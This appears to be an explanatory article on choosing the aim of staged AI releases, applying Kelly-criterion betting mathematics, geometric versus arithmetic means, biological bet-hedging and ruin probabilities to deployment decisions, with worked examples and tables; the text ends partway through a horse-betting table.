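# Lower variance or faster growth: choosing the aim of staged AI releases

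## What are developers choosing between when they stage an AI release?

A developer that has finished a new AI model can switch every user to it today, or give it to 1 percent of users first and widen access later. Engineers call the slower approach a staged rollout. At each step, the developer decides whether to continue, hold or withdraw the model or feature. The practice comes from ordinary software. Google's *Release app updates with staged rollouts* describes how a phone app's developer can send an update to a randomly chosen percentage of users, then raise the percentage or halt the rollout. AI companies now do something similar with more at stake. Quartz (2026) reported that OpenAI planned to start its GPT-5.6 model with 20 partners. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes pausing access to another model after limited internal use revealed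 failures that the company's tests had missed.

Both routes can harm users. Suppose the developer has 100 million users and the new model has a fault that harms one user in 10,000. A full release harms about 10,000 people if nobody catches the fault in time. A 1 percent release harms about 100, and the developer can stop the rollout there. In the Android Developers Blog (2018), Google's engineers gave much the same reason for staging app updates.

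If the new model is better than the old one, a cautious release makes the other 99 million users wait for it until the first stage ends, and the developer forgoes whatever they would have paid for it in that time. Li, Mao and Bojinov (2023) point out in *Balancing Risk and Reward*, a paper on how to schedule such rollouts, that this opportunity cost adds up quickly at companies that ship thousands of features a year. A small first stage can also miss rare faults, since one that affects one user in 10 million would probably not show up among the first million.

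A developer faces this choice repeatedly, and seldom about one model alone. At any time it has a deployment portfolio, meaning all the models, versions, user groups and uses it has in service. The long-run result of these choices matters most, and gamblers, investors and biologists have already studied similar problems. Biologists study bet-hedging, in which organisms accept lower average success in return for less variation in success across generations. Nobody seems to have applied that work directly to AI releases, so doing so is an inference that is only as good as the resemblance between releases and the mathematical models.

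### Adding and multiplying

A series of results can combine by addition or by multiplication. In an additive process, each result adds or subtracts an amount that doesn't depend on what came before. Someone who saves $50 one month and overspends by $40 the next is $10 up, whether they started with $100 or $100,000. In a multiplicative process, each result multiplies the current total. An investment that gains 50 percent and loses 40 percent, in either order, ends at 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 of its starting value, a loss of 10 percent.

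Peters and Gell-Mann (2014), in *Evaluating gambles using dynamics*, applied the same sequence of coin tosses to an additive and a multiplicative gamble, each starting with $1. In the additive gamble, heads adds 50 cents and tails takes away 40 cents. In the multiplicative gamble, heads adds 50 percent of current wealth and tails takes away 40 percent. The player's wealth rose in the additive gamble and decayed in the multiplicative one.

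A player starts with $100 and tosses a coin 100 times. If each head adds $50 and each tail subtracts $40, the player needs at least 45 heads to finish ahead, and about 86 percent of players get them (assuming they may go into debt along the way). If each head on the same coin instead adds 50 percent and each tail subtracts 40 percent, the player needs at least 56 heads, and about 14 percent get them.

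Peters and Gell-Mann add that we may choose which gamble to play, but not how it repeats. A developer cannot decide whether its gains and losses compound, so somebody has to find out.

### One gamble, two averages

Two kinds of average go with the two kinds of process. Write l₁ and l₂ for the factors by which a good round and a bad round multiply wealth, and p₁ and p₂ for their probabilities. The arithmetic mean E is the ordinary average. The geometric mean G is the factor that, repeated every round, would give the same long-run result as the real mixture of good and bad rounds:

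E = p₁l₁ + p₂l₂

log G = p₁ log l₁ + p₂ log l₂

Suppose a player stakes everything on a fair coin each round, gaining 50 percent or losing 40 percent. E is (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05 and G is the square root of 1.5 × 0.6, or about 0.95, so players gain 5 percent a round on average, although the typical player loses about 5 percent.

Two rounds are enough to see how both can be true. A player who begins with $100 has $225 after two heads, $90 after one of each in either order, and $36 after two tails. The average of those four equally likely results is $110.25, and three of the four players have lost money. Over more rounds the gap becomes enormous:

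| Rounds | Average wealth | Median wealth | Players ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $163 | $59 | 38% |
| 20 | $265 | $35 | 25% |
| 100 | $13,150 | $0.52 | 14% |

The average is correct, but after 100 rounds only about one player in a hundred has more than that. As *Cooperation in a non-Ergodic World on a Network* (2024) explains for this same gamble, almost all players end with negligible wealth, while a few grow exponentially richer and pull the average up.

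The same arithmetic applies to biological populations. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) describes a population that is equally likely to double or shrink to a third of its size. The population dwindles because the geometric mean of these two factors is about 0.82, even though their arithmetic mean is 7/6.

The arithmetic mean is still useful in some cases. If a very large group of players pooled their money after every round and shared it equally, each would gain about 5 percent a round. Peters and Gell-Mann grant this but set it aside because they are interested in an individual who has no such group to share with. A single developer is mostly in that position, since it has only one history. Someone who cares about the total across many developers might reasonably give the arithmetic mean more weight, as long as the developers' fortunes are independent.

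### Three aims

A developer that wants a good long run of releases could mean at least three things by "good".

*Expected-value maximisation* means choosing the policy with the highest average outcome, whatever its spread. *Log-growth maximisation* means choosing the policy with the highest average logarithm of growth, or equivalently the highest geometric mean. Gamblers and investors call this the Kelly criterion. *Volatility minimisation* means choosing the policy whose growth rate varies least from period to period, even when long-run growth is lower. Volatility here is measured as variance, the average squared distance from the mean.

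Lower variance and faster growth can require very different choices. *A new long-term measure of sustainable growth under uncertainty* (Okabe and Yoshimura, 2022) gives the example of a female cabbage butterfly that divides her eggs between two habitats. The rich habitat multiplies the eggs laid there by 5 in two years out of three, but in the remaining year grazing animals destroy nearly everything and the factor is 0.005. The poor habitat is safe, and its factor is always 0.7.

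Expected value is highest with every egg in the rich habitat, where numbers more than triple on average. But the geometric mean is only 0.5, so the lineage typically halves each generation. Volatility is lowest, at zero, with every egg in the poor habitat, but the lineage then shrinks by 30 percent every generation. Log growth is highest with 62 percent of the eggs in the rich habitat. The lineage then typically multiplies by about 1.45 each generation, even though it would decline in either habitat alone.

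Okabe and Yoshimura chose those numbers, and others would favor the steady policy more. If the factor in the safe habitat were 1.1, the most cautious butterfly would have a growing lineage. Still, "steady" only means that results vary little, whether they are trending up or down. A developer that holds back every improvement may have very steady results for the same reason as the butterfly in the poor habitat.

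People use "growth maximisation" for maximising both expected value and expected log growth, which causes much of the confusion in discussions of these aims. Whitmeyer (2026), in *To Gamble, Perchance to Grow*, follows the usage now common in finance, where a growth-optimal investor maximises expected log growth. But *Beating the market with a bad predictive model* (2020) introduces the Kelly criterion as the search for the portfolio with the highest long-term expected value, and treats that as equivalent to the highest geometric growth rate. It then gives the logarithmic formula, so the error is in the wording. Still, a player who took the wording literally would stake everything in the coin gamble, while a player who used the formula would stake only a quarter of current wealth on each toss.

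The choice also depends on how far ahead developers look. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) notes that the geometric mean determines which strategy wins in the long-term limit, but that maximising the arithmetic mean may be better over a single step. The aim of growing as fast as possible is therefore incomplete unless it specifies which average to maximise and over how long.

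Log growth and low volatility are separate quantities, though people confuse them too, probably because variance reduces compound growth. *Fractional Growth Portfolio Investment* (2021) defines separate symbols for the expected log-return per unit of time and its variance, and observes that an investor who maximises the first without regard for the second must accept large swings. Tal and Tran (2020), in *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited*, plot both quantities for a simple population model and find that the growth-maximising strategy is far from the point of least variance.

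Researchers disagree about which aim a decision-maker should have. Peters and Adamou (2018), in *The time interpretation of expected utility theory*, argue that an average over imagined worlds matters little to someone who will live through only one of them, and that long-run growth is the natural aim. The economist Paul Samuelson objected to making log growth a universal rule. Responding to him, Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, lists advantages of the log rule, including the highest median wealth, but concedes that it can require extremely large bets when a short-term opportunity looks favourable. A developer can use the mathematics to rank policies once somebody has picked an aim, but not to determine how much a bad year matters to the people who have to live through it.

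### What counts as ruin

Ruin is a loss after which the process cannot continue; for a population, that is extinction. The player in the coin gamble never reaches that point, because each losing toss leaves 60 percent of the player's money. *Ergodicity-breaking reveals time optimal decision making in humans* (2019) warns that such gambles lead to ruin, but it uses the word for a long decline towards zero. Ruin in the strict sense would require a minimum sum below which the player could not continue.

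Sometimes the floor is zero. *Non-genetic variability* (Levien, Min and colleagues, 2020) describes a bettor who doubles any money staked on a winning horse and loses any money staked on a losing one. With a 60 percent chance of winning each race, staking everything gives the highest expected wealth, about 6.2 times the starting sum after ten races, but the chance of having any money left by then is only 0.6 percent. A bettor who keeps staking everything will eventually lose it all.

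In other models the floor lies above zero. Tal and Tran count a lineage as lost once it falls to a set extinction threshold, because a lineage with excellent long-run growth can still become very small at some point. The chance of falling to the threshold is the interim ruin risk. A positive growth rate does not remove this risk, and maximising growth does not minimise it. In Okabe and Yoshimura's butterfly model, growth is highest when 62 percent of the eggs are laid in the rich habitat, but the lineage's chance of ending up below a small threshold after a long time is lowest when that share is 41 percent.

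The floor is harder to place for a developer. Li and colleagues have the company set a loss budget before a rollout begins, and they define ruin as the point when total losses across the stages use up that budget. Reaching that point is a useful signal to stop, but the company is still in business. Bankruptcy or a legal ban on its models would be ruin in the full sense for the developer. Irreparable harm to the public may be ruin for people who had no say in the release, even if the developer carries on. The argument for steadiness changes with the floor, so anyone who makes it should first say which floor they mean.

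### What has to be true of AI releases

The case for trading average gain for steadiness depends on three conditions, and AI releases may or may not meet them.

*Outcomes compound.* A success must enlarge the base on which the next release builds by some proportion, and a failure must shrink it by some proportion. If results add up instead, the arithmetic mean is the right guide to the long run, and variance matters mainly because a bad streak might reach the floor.

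*Draws are independent.* The models of Tal and Tran and of Okabe and Yoshimura draw each generation's conditions independently, so good and bad periods even out over time. Independence between individuals also matters. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations that began with 100 individuals. A formula that treated the 100 lines of descent as independent did not match the results, because all the lines went through the same good and bad years. Survival would have been much more likely if the lines had lived in different places. Users who all depend on one AI model are more like the lines that went through the same years.

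In these models, a population dies out when ordinary bad periods add up until it hits the floor, so smaller swings can protect it. If an AI release could instead cause ruin in a single event, however well the preceding years went, a developer could smooth out its ordinary gains and losses without reducing that danger. The developer would have to lower the hazard, which is the probability that a given release causes ruin when no earlier one has.

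## Why does variance slow down growth that compounds?

When results compound, a loss takes away more than an equal percentage gain adds. A company that grows by 10 percent one year and shrinks by 10 percent the next ends at 99 percent of its starting size. If it grows by 50 percent and then shrinks by 50 percent, it ends at 75 percent. The average yearly change is zero in both cases, so the difference comes from the size of the swings.

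### The long-run growth rate

Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, which makes compound growth easier to average. Suppose a player's wealth starts at W₀ and multiplies by R₁ in the first round, R₂ in the second, and so on for T rounds. Then

log(W_T / W₀) = log R₁ + log R₂ + … + log R_T

Dividing both sides by T leaves the growth per round on the left and an ordinary average on the right. If each round's factor is drawn independently from the same distribution, then by the law of large numbers that average converges to its expected value, E[log R], as the number of rounds grows. E[log R] is the logarithm of the geometric mean.

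Levien and colleagues calculate that, over many repeated bets, both expected log growth and the variance around it rise in proportion to the number of rounds. The typical departure from expected log growth is the square root of the variance, so 100 times as many rounds bring 100 times the expected log growth but only 10 times the departure. The growth rate therefore becomes predictable, though two players with the same policy can still end up with very different amounts of money through luck.

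To see where variance comes in, let r be the return in a round, so that a 10 percent gain means r = 0.1 and the factor is 1 + r. For small returns, log(1 + r) is close to r − r²/2. Averaging over rounds gives

long-run growth ≈ mean return − ½ × variance

Strictly, the average of r² is the variance plus the square of the mean return, but that square is tiny when returns are small. Unusually good rounds add to the variance just as bad ones do, so the formula subtracts more for both.

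The approximation fails when losses are large. Suppose an investment gains 10 percent in 99 rounds out of 100 and loses 99.9 percent in the other one. Its mean return is 8.9 percent and half its variance is 0.6 percent, so the formula gives growth of 8.3 percent a round. The true figure, E[log R], is 2.5 percent. If the rare loss is 100 percent instead, the formula still gives 8.3 percent, but an investor who carries on will eventually lose everything. Variance hardly changes because it depends on distance from the mean, and a loss of 99.9 percent is almost as far from the mean as a loss of 100 percent.

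### How much to stake

In the coin gamble that gains 50 percent or loses 40 percent, suppose the player no longer stakes everything, but only a fraction f of current wealth each round, and keeps the rest aside. Wealth then multiplies by 1 + 0.5f after heads and 1 − 0.4f after tails, and long-run growth is

g(f) = ½ log(1 + 0.5f) + ½ log(1 − 0.4f)

| Share staked | Mean return | Half the variance | Long-run growth per round |
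|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 0.63% | 0.16% | 0.47% |
| 25% | 1.25% | 0.63% | 0.62% |
| 50% | 2.50% | 2.53% | 0 |
| 75% | 3.75% | 5.70% | −1.91% |
| 100% | 5.00% | 10.13% | −5.27% |

Doubling the stake doubles the mean return but quadruples the variance. At small stakes, the extra return raises growth more than the extra variance lowers it, so growth rises until the player stakes a quarter of current wealth. Beyond that point growth falls, and if the player stakes more than half, their wealth shrinks in the long run even though every bet is favourable.

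The curve is quite flat near its peak. A player who stakes half the best amount gives up half the mean return but avoids three quarters of the variance penalty, and so keeps about 75 percent of the maximum growth. Gamblers call staking less this way fractional Kelly, and they do it mainly to protect against deep losses along the way.

### Kelly's gambler and Breiman's theorems

The Kelly criterion comes from a paper on communication, *A New Interpretation of Information Rate*. Kelly (1956) imagined a gambler with a private wire that carries the results of baseball games before other people know them. The teams are evenly matched and the gambler can bet at even money, but the wire is noisy, so each tip is right with probability q and wrong with probability p.

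Like the bettor on horse races, this gambler would maximize expected capital by staking everything on every tip, but would eventually lose it all. If the gambler stakes a fraction ℓ instead, long-run growth is q log(1 + ℓ) + p log(1 − ℓ), which peaks at ℓ = q − p. If tips are right 60 percent of the time, the gambler should stake 20 percent of current capital, which would then grow by about 2 percent a game over the long run. Kelly also found that the highest possible growth rate, measured in base-2 logarithms, equals the rate at which the wire carries information. If tips are right only half the time, the wire carries no information and the highest possible growth rate is zero.

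Kelly chose the logarithm because logarithms add up over repeated bets, so the law of large numbers applies to them. His choice did not depend on how much the gambler values money. He noted that his rule would be wrong if, for example, the gambler's wife let him bet one dollar a week but not reinvest his winnings. The gambler should then put the whole dollar on the bet with the highest expected return, and over time he will almost certainly get ahead of anyone who divides it differently.

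Kelly proved only that his gambler would overtake anyone who staked some other fixed share. Five years later, Breiman's *Optimal Gambling Systems for Favorable Games* extended the comparison to rivals who change their bets as they go. Its first theorem shows that, as the target wealth grows, no other policy reaches it sooner on average than maximising log growth. A rival's delay equals its total expected shortfall in log growth divided by the best growth rate. In the coin gamble, multiplying wealth by 1,000 takes about 1,110 rounds on average for a player who stakes 25 percent and about 1,480 for one who stakes 12.5 percent.

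His other two theorems compare wealth after the same number of rounds. The ratio of a rival's wealth to the log-growth player's settles at a finite limit, and the expected value of that limit is at most 1. If the rival's total shortfall in log growth grows without bound, and the rival never risks total loss on a single bet, the ratio falls to zero, so the log-growth player eventually has more than any given multiple of the rival's wealth.

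These results mostly concern the very long run. For a target of fixed size, Breiman proved that the Kelly policy takes at most a constant number of rounds more than the quickest policy, but he could not find the quickest policy. He conjectured that a gambler should make Kelly bets while their wealth is below some threshold and, above it, try to reach the target in a single round. *How Not to Win a Million Dollars* (Hayes, 2011) disproved this 50 years later, so even a gambler who only wants to reach a known sum quickly has no simple rule that is exactly right.

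### Seeds that wait

Biologists arrived at the same mathematics by way of plants. In 1966 Dan Cohen modelled an annual plant whose seeds have no way of telling whether the coming year will be good or bad. Some germinate and some stay dormant in the soil. In a simple version of the model, a dormant seed always survives, a seed that germinates in a good year leaves Y new seeds, and a seed that germinates in a bad year leaves none. If bad years have probability b, log growth is highest when the dormant share is

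b × Y / (Y − 1)

as long as this comes to less than 1. When Y is large, the best dormant share is close to the frequency of bad years. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* solves the same problem for bacteria that can double or lie dormant. Y is then 2, and the best dormant share is twice the frequency of bad periods.

Suppose a plant leaves 100 seeds in a good year and none in a bad year, and one year in five is bad. Expected value is highest if every seed germinates, which yields an average of 80 seeds for each one, but the whole line then dies in the first bad year. Volatility is lowest if every seed stays dormant, but then the line never grows. Log growth is highest if about 20 percent of the seeds stay dormant, and the line then typically multiplies by about 24 a year.

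Richard Lewontin and Cohen treated the general case in 1969. In their model, as Levien and colleagues describe it, a population multiplies by a random factor R each generation, so the logarithm of its size takes a random walk with an average step of E[log R]. Unless that average is positive, the population eventually dies out, even if the arithmetic mean of R is high. Field data also show the trade-off. In 22 years of data on desert annuals in Arizona, the ecologist Larry Venable found that species whose success varied more from year to year germinated a smaller share of their seeds.

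A field pattern like this could have other causes, so a controlled test is stronger evidence. *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa* (Graham, Smith and Simons, 2014) reports such a test on a mould whose spores can lie dormant. The dormant share of spores evolved under five regimes that differed in how often an unpredictable bad year struck. If selection favoured the highest arithmetic mean, dormancy should have disappeared wherever the chance of a bad year was below one half. Instead, the final dormant share was proportional to the frequency of bad years. The pattern held for 12 genetic lineages and 88 independently evolving samples, and the dormant share rose or fell depending on where a sample started.

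The experimenters chose the good and bad years to fit Cohen's model, so their result is good evidence of what selection does under those conditions but little evidence of how common those conditions are in nature. The result also fits poorly with volatility minimisation, because the steadiest population in the simple model stays entirely dormant, and the mould did not evolve towards that.

### One safe type or a mix

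An organism can reduce variance in two ways. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual follows the same strategy, which does tolerably well in all conditions. In diversified bet-hedging, a single lineage produces several types, each suited to different conditions. Cohen's plant diversifies, since some of its seeds germinate while others wait.

*Bet-hedging* (Starrfelt and Kokko, 2012) compares both with ordinary specialisation, using an example that other biologists devised in 1987. Wet and dry years are equally likely, and every plant experiences the same weather. The numbers below give relative reproductive success, so a value under 1 does not mean the plant is dying out.

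| Type of plant | Dry year | Wet year | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.775 |
| Generalist (conservative) | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mix of both specialists (diversified) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest arithmetic mean of the four but would still replace either specialist over time. The mix, which produces 44 percent dry-year plants and 56 percent wet-year plants, would in turn replace the generalist. If the two started with equal numbers, the mixed lineage would typically be between three and four times as numerous as the generalist after 100 years, even though its results vary and the generalist's do not.

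Raising the share of dry-year plants to about 49 percent would make the mix perfectly steady and lower its geometric mean only very slightly, from 0.7954 to 0.7951. In this example, a plant that diversifies well gets nearly all the available steadiness without giving up any long-run growth, and the rest by giving up almost none. The generalist gives up much more growth for the same steadiness.

The mix works because wet and dry years affect its two types differently. Starrfelt and Kokko say that conservative bet-hedging reduces the variance in each individual's success, while diversified bet-hedging reduces the correlation in success between individuals of the same lineage. They place the two on a continuum because a lineage can do some of each. By analogy, a developer could give everyone one cautious, thoroughly tested model or keep several different models in service. The second approach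 helps only to the extent that the models fail under different conditions.

How quickly conditions change also matters. If good and bad spells alternate many times within one lifetime, they even out for each individual before it reproduces. *Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems* cites theoretical work in which bet-hedging then becomes less useful and specialists do better.

### Samuelson's objection

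None of this means anyone has to maximise log growth. Kelly granted that, if the game stops after a set number of bets, the best stake depends on how the gambler values having a fortune compared with being broke. Paul Samuelson argued this for decades, including in a short paper written in words of one syllable, Samuelson (1979), *Why we should not make mean log of wealth big*. He conceded that over enough rounds the log-growth player would almost certainly "beat me who acts to meet my own tastes for risk", but he did not accept this as a reason to change his tastes.

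Economists represent such tastes with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth, and assume that people maximise its expected value. The logarithm is one of many such functions. In the coin gamble, someone who values each extra dollar equally should stake everything, someone with logarithmic utility should stake 25 percent, and someone whose utility is −1/wealth, and who therefore minds losses more, should stake about 12.5 percent. Each person's best stake is the same whether 10 rounds lie ahead or 10,000, so a long horizon doesn't make maximising log growth the right aim for everyone.

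*The Importance of Unlikely Events* (Eden, Larry Samuelson and Steiner, 2025) explains why the law of large numbers is not enough to identify the best policy over a long horizon. As the horizon grows, runs with an unusual share of good or bad rounds become extremely rare, but their effect on final wealth becomes extremely large. For most utility functions, this effect on wealth is large enough that one or two unusual shares of good rounds determine the best policy.

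In the coin gamble, if players stake everything for 100 rounds, the largest contribution to their average wealth comes from runs with about 71 heads, and only about one player in 60,000 gets that many or more. A person who cares about average wealth is in effect betting on being that player. A person with utility −1/wealth gives extra weight to unlucky runs, and stakes what a log-growth player would stake if the coin came up heads only 47 percent of the time. Eden and colleagues prove more generally that if investors' attitude to a given percentage gamble doesn't depend on how rich they are, they choose the Kelly policy for a distorted set of odds. These odds are optimistic if the investors are only moderately averse to risk and pessimistic if they are more averse. Eden and colleagues take no position on which attitude people ought to have.

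Supporters of the Kelly criterion have mostly replied by narrowing their claims. Ziemba agrees that the criterion maximises only logarithmic utility, and shows how badly it can do by simulating a bettor who starts with $1,000 and uses it to size 700 bets, each with an average profit of 14 cents per dollar staked. Of 1,000 runs, the median ended with $17,269, and 166 ended with more than 100 times the starting sum. But 130 ended with no gain, and the worst ended with $18.

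Ziemba also cites replies by two other theorists. Harry Markowitz argued that the log-growth policy can fairly be said to do better in the long run, because an investor who follows it almost surely pulls ahead at some point and stays ahead. He added that an investor with a finite life and money to spend soon might still reasonably choose another policy. David Luenberger studied investors who judge an infinite sequence of wealth only by its eventual behaviour. He found that some should maximise mean log growth, while others should trade it off against the variance of log growth.

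Luenberger's result makes it reasonable to dislike volatility for its own sake, as well as for slowing growth. But it is easy to confuse these two reasons and count variance twice.

Suppose a developer's results compound, and it can choose between two release policies. Under the bolder policy, its business grows by 32 percent or shrinks by 8 percent each period, with equal probability. Under the steadier policy, it grows by 10 percent or 6 percent, also with equal probability. The bolder policy has the higher mean return, 12 percent against 8 percent, and about 100 times the variance. Variance reduces compound growth, but expected log growth, E[log R], already includes that reduction, and it is still higher for the bolder policy, at 9.7 percent against 7.7 percent. After 20 periods, the developer would typically be about 7 times its original size under the bolder policy and 4.6 times under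 the steadier one. To justify the steadier policy, the developer would need a reason that log growth leaves out, such as a floor it might hit in a run of bad periods, or harm to people who don't share in the later gains.

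## How much growth is worth giving up to avoid ruin?

A floor on the developer's size can reverse the choice between the bolder and the steadier release policy. Suppose the developer's lenders will close it down if it ever shrinks to 80 percent of its present size. Under the steadier policy, the business grows by at least 6 percent every period, so it never reaches the floor. Under the bolder policy, three losses of 8 percent at the start would close it, and the chance of ever hitting the floor is about one in seven. The developer has to decide whether the bolder policy's extra growth, about 2 percentage points a period, is worth that risk.

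### The chance of ever hitting the floor

Suppose the logarithm of a developer's size rises by m per period on average, with variance v, and starts a distance x above the logarithm of the floor. If the floor is half the starting size, for example, x is log 2, or about 0.69. As long as m is positive,

chance of ever hitting the floor ≈ exp(−2mx/v)

If m is zero or negative, the developer is certain to hit the floor eventually. Thorp (2006) gives an equivalent formula for gamblers in *The Kelly Criterion in Blackjack Sports Betting, and the Stock Market*. Cavallero (2023) gives the full derivation in *Optimal growth in an uncertain environment*, a thesis on betting and biological bet-hedging.

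A shorter argument gives the same answer. Let D be the current distance above the floor, starting at x. The quantity exp(−θD) is 1 at the floor and close to 0 far above it. If the steps in log size are normally distributed with mean m and variance v, the average of this quantity is multiplied by exp(−θm + θ²v/2) each period, so it stays constant when θ = 2m/v. In the end the developer has either hit the floor, where the quantity is 1, or grown away from it for good, where the quantity is 0. The final average is therefore the chance of hitting the floor, and because the average never changed, that chance equals the starting value, exp(−2mx/v).

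Suppose log growth averages 2 percent a period with a standard deviation of 20 percent, so the variance v is 0.04, and the floor is at half the starting size. The chance of ever hitting the floor is then one half. Doubling the growth rate, halving the variance, or lowering the floor to a quarter of the starting size would each reduce that chance to one quarter.

The chance of ruin depends on growth and variance only through their ratio, so lowering variance can be the wrong choice even for someone who cares only about survival. If the developer halved its variance but lost three quarters of its growth, its chance of hitting the floor would rise from 50 percent to about 71 percent.

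Most of the risk comes early. In the same example, about two thirds of it falls within the first 25 periods. Cavallero explains that average growth soon outpaces the swings around it, so a process that survives its first years is usually far above the floor.

The formula is an approximation because it assumes many small steps. Cavallero checked it against 4,000 simulated runs of 100 horse races and found that it matched them on average. The simulated risk moved in jumps as the floor rose, though, because each bet wins or loses a fixed amount. The formula is less accurate when gains and losses are very uneven. For the bolder release policy, it gives a 26 percent chance of hitting the floor, nearly double the true figure, because the policy's large gains add to the variance without bringing it closer to the floor.

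### Staking a share of the best bet

The ruin formula makes it possible to put a price on fractional Kelly. Suppose a player stakes a share c of the growth-maximising bet. In continuous time, where the player makes very many very small bets, mean log growth is (c − c²/2)k and its variance is c²k, where k is the variance at the full stake. The ratio 2m/v then comes to 2/c − 1, whatever k is, so the chance of ever falling to a fraction a of the starting sum is

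a^(2/c − 1)

| Share of the best bet | Share of maximum growth | Chance of ever falling to a half | Chance of ever falling to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 44% | 0.8% | 0.00001% |
| 50% | 75% | 12.5% | 0.1% |
| 75% | 94% | 31% | 2.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 50% | 10% |
| 150% | 75% | 79% | 46% |
| 200% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

A player who moves from full Kelly to half Kelly gives up a quarter of maximum growth, and the chance of ever falling to half their starting size drops from 1/2 to 1/8. Moving on to quarter Kelly gives up another 31 percent of maximum growth and removes most of the remaining 1/8 chance, a much smaller reduction in risk. Anyone who would be ruined at half their starting size should probably make the first move. The second is reasonable only if ruin is very bad, or if the level that counts as ruin is close to the starting size.

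Staking more than the growth-maximizing amount is a mistake whether the aim is faster growth or avoiding ruin. In the coin gamble, wealth grows almost equally fast whether a player stakes 12.5 percent or 37.5 percent of current wealth on each bet. But the chance of ever falling to half the starting wealth is roughly 13 percent with the smaller stake and 79 percent with the larger one.

A cautious player's slower growth can also take a long time to show. Thorp considers an even-money bet on a coin that comes up heads 51 percent of the time, where staking 2 percent of current wealth gives the fastest long-run growth. After 10,000 tosses, the chance of being no better off than at the start is 7 percent for a player who stakes 1 percent (half Kelly), 16 percent for one who stakes 2 percent (full Kelly) and 31 percent for one who stakes 3 percent. If the half-Kelly and full-Kelly players bet on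 the same tosses, the half-Kelly player is still ahead about 31 percent of the time.

The share staked need not stay fixed. A player with $100 who must not fall to $50 could set $50 aside and stake the growth-maximising share of the rest. The player then starts at half Kelly and approaches full Kelly as wealth grows. As long as no single bet can lose all the money outside the reserve, the player never falls to $50. Wealth still grows at the maximum rate over the long run, because the reserve becomes a negligible part of it. However, the player ends up permanently behind, with $50 plus half of what a full-Kelly player would have after the same tosses. Hakobyan and Lototsky (2025), in *Optimal Betting*, note that earlier research on combining growth with safety also found that some of the best strategies involve adjusting the stake over time.

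A developer could take fewer risks while one run of bad results would ruin it, and more once it is well established. Similarly, in the simulations in *Evolutionary adaptation through bet-hedging in finite populations under fluctuating environments* (2026), safer strategies win when the population starts small and growth maximisation wins when it starts large. But this advice concerns the developer's own survival. If ruin means irreparable harm to the public, a larger developer may be closer to it, because more people depend on its models.

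### Setting a limit on losses

Fractional Kelly shrinks every bet by the same proportion. Busseti, Ryu and Boyd (2016), in *Risk-Constrained Kelly Gambling*, look for the best mix of bets under an explicit limit on the drawdown, which is how far wealth falls below its starting value. Their gambler repeatedly divides all current wealth between several risky bets and cash. The aim is to maximise expected log growth, E[log R], where R is again the growth factor for one round, subject to

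P(lowest wealth ever reached < α) < β

Wealth starts at 1. With α = 0.7 and β = 0.1, the gambler's chance of ever losing more than 30 percent of the starting sum must be less than 10 percent.

This limit depends on every path that wealth might take, which makes the problem very hard to solve directly. Busseti and colleagues replace the limit with a stricter condition on a single round:

E[R^(−λ)] ≤ 1, where λ = log β / log α

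The proof resembles the argument for the ruin formula, but it does not need normally distributed steps. Wealth to the power −λ starts at 1 and grows as wealth falls, and the condition prevents its average from rising. If the gambler stops as soon as wealth falls below α, the quantity at that point is more than α^(−λ), which equals 1/β, or 10 in the example. A positive quantity whose average is at most 1 has less than a one in ten chance of exceeding 10, so the chance of wealth falling below α stays within the original limit.

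The new condition is convex: any blend of two acceptable mixes of bets is also acceptable, so standard software can reliably find the best mix. The condition also limits deeper falls. With λ at 6.46, as in the example, the chance of ever losing half the starting sum is at most 1.1 percent. When the bets are small, the condition amounts to keeping 2m/v at or above λ, as the ruin formula would require.

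Busseti and colleagues tested the method on a game with 19 risky bets and 100 possible outcomes, using 10,000 simulated runs of 100 rounds each. With Kelly bets, wealth grew by 6.2 percent a round, but in about 40 percent of runs it fell by more than 30 percent at some point. When they set the condition to guarantee that the risk of such a fall stayed below 10 percent, growth was 4.3 percent and the simulated risk was 7.3 percent, so the guarantee was somewhat stricter than necessary. When they relaxed λ until the simulated risk was about 10 percent, growth rose to 4.7 percent, compared with about 3.5 percent for fractional Kelly at the same risk.

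The method did better here because it changed the mix of bets as well as the total stake. The Kelly gambler put a large share of wealth on one bet, and fractional Kelly keeps the same proportions between bets, whereas the risk-constrained gambler spread more money over the others. In a second game, with a continuous range of returns, the risk-constrained method and fractional Kelly performed almost identically. A developer might likewise do better by changing which models and uses it deploys than by scaling back every release equally, but, as in the second game, the extra effort may gain nothing.

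Neither the Kelly criterion nor the risk-constrained version accepts a mix of bets that could lose everything in one round, however unlikely that is. The Kelly criterion rules it out because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, and the risk-constrained version also does so because zero to the power −λ is infinite. If every release carried some tiny chance of disaster, a developer following either rule literally would release nothing. The developer would need to decide how much hazard to accept, and neither method provides a way to do that.

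### The price of a steadier path

*Phase transitions in optimal betting strategies* (Dinis, Unterberger and Lacoste, 2020) plots the highest growth rate a gambler can get at each level of standard deviation, the square root of variance. The gambler bets on horse races, and the two-horse case can be worked out by hand. Horse A wins 20 percent of races, but the bookmaker sets the odds as if it won 40 percent, so a winning bet returns 2.5 times the stake on A and about 1.67 times on B. The gambler divides all current capital between the two horses before every race.

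Log growth is highest when the division matches the true chances, with 20 percent on A and 80 percent on B. Putting 40 percent on A and 60 percent on B removes all risk, because the gambler then gets back exactly the sum staked whichever horse wins. The useful choices lie between these two:

| Share on horse A | Growth per race | Standard deviation | Growth given up per point of standard deviation removed |
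|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.2% | 39.2% | |
| 25% | 8.5% | 27.7% | 0.06 |
| 30% | 6.6% | 17.7% | 0.19 |
| 35% | 3.7% | 8.5% | 0.31 |
| 40% | 0% | 0% | 0.44 |

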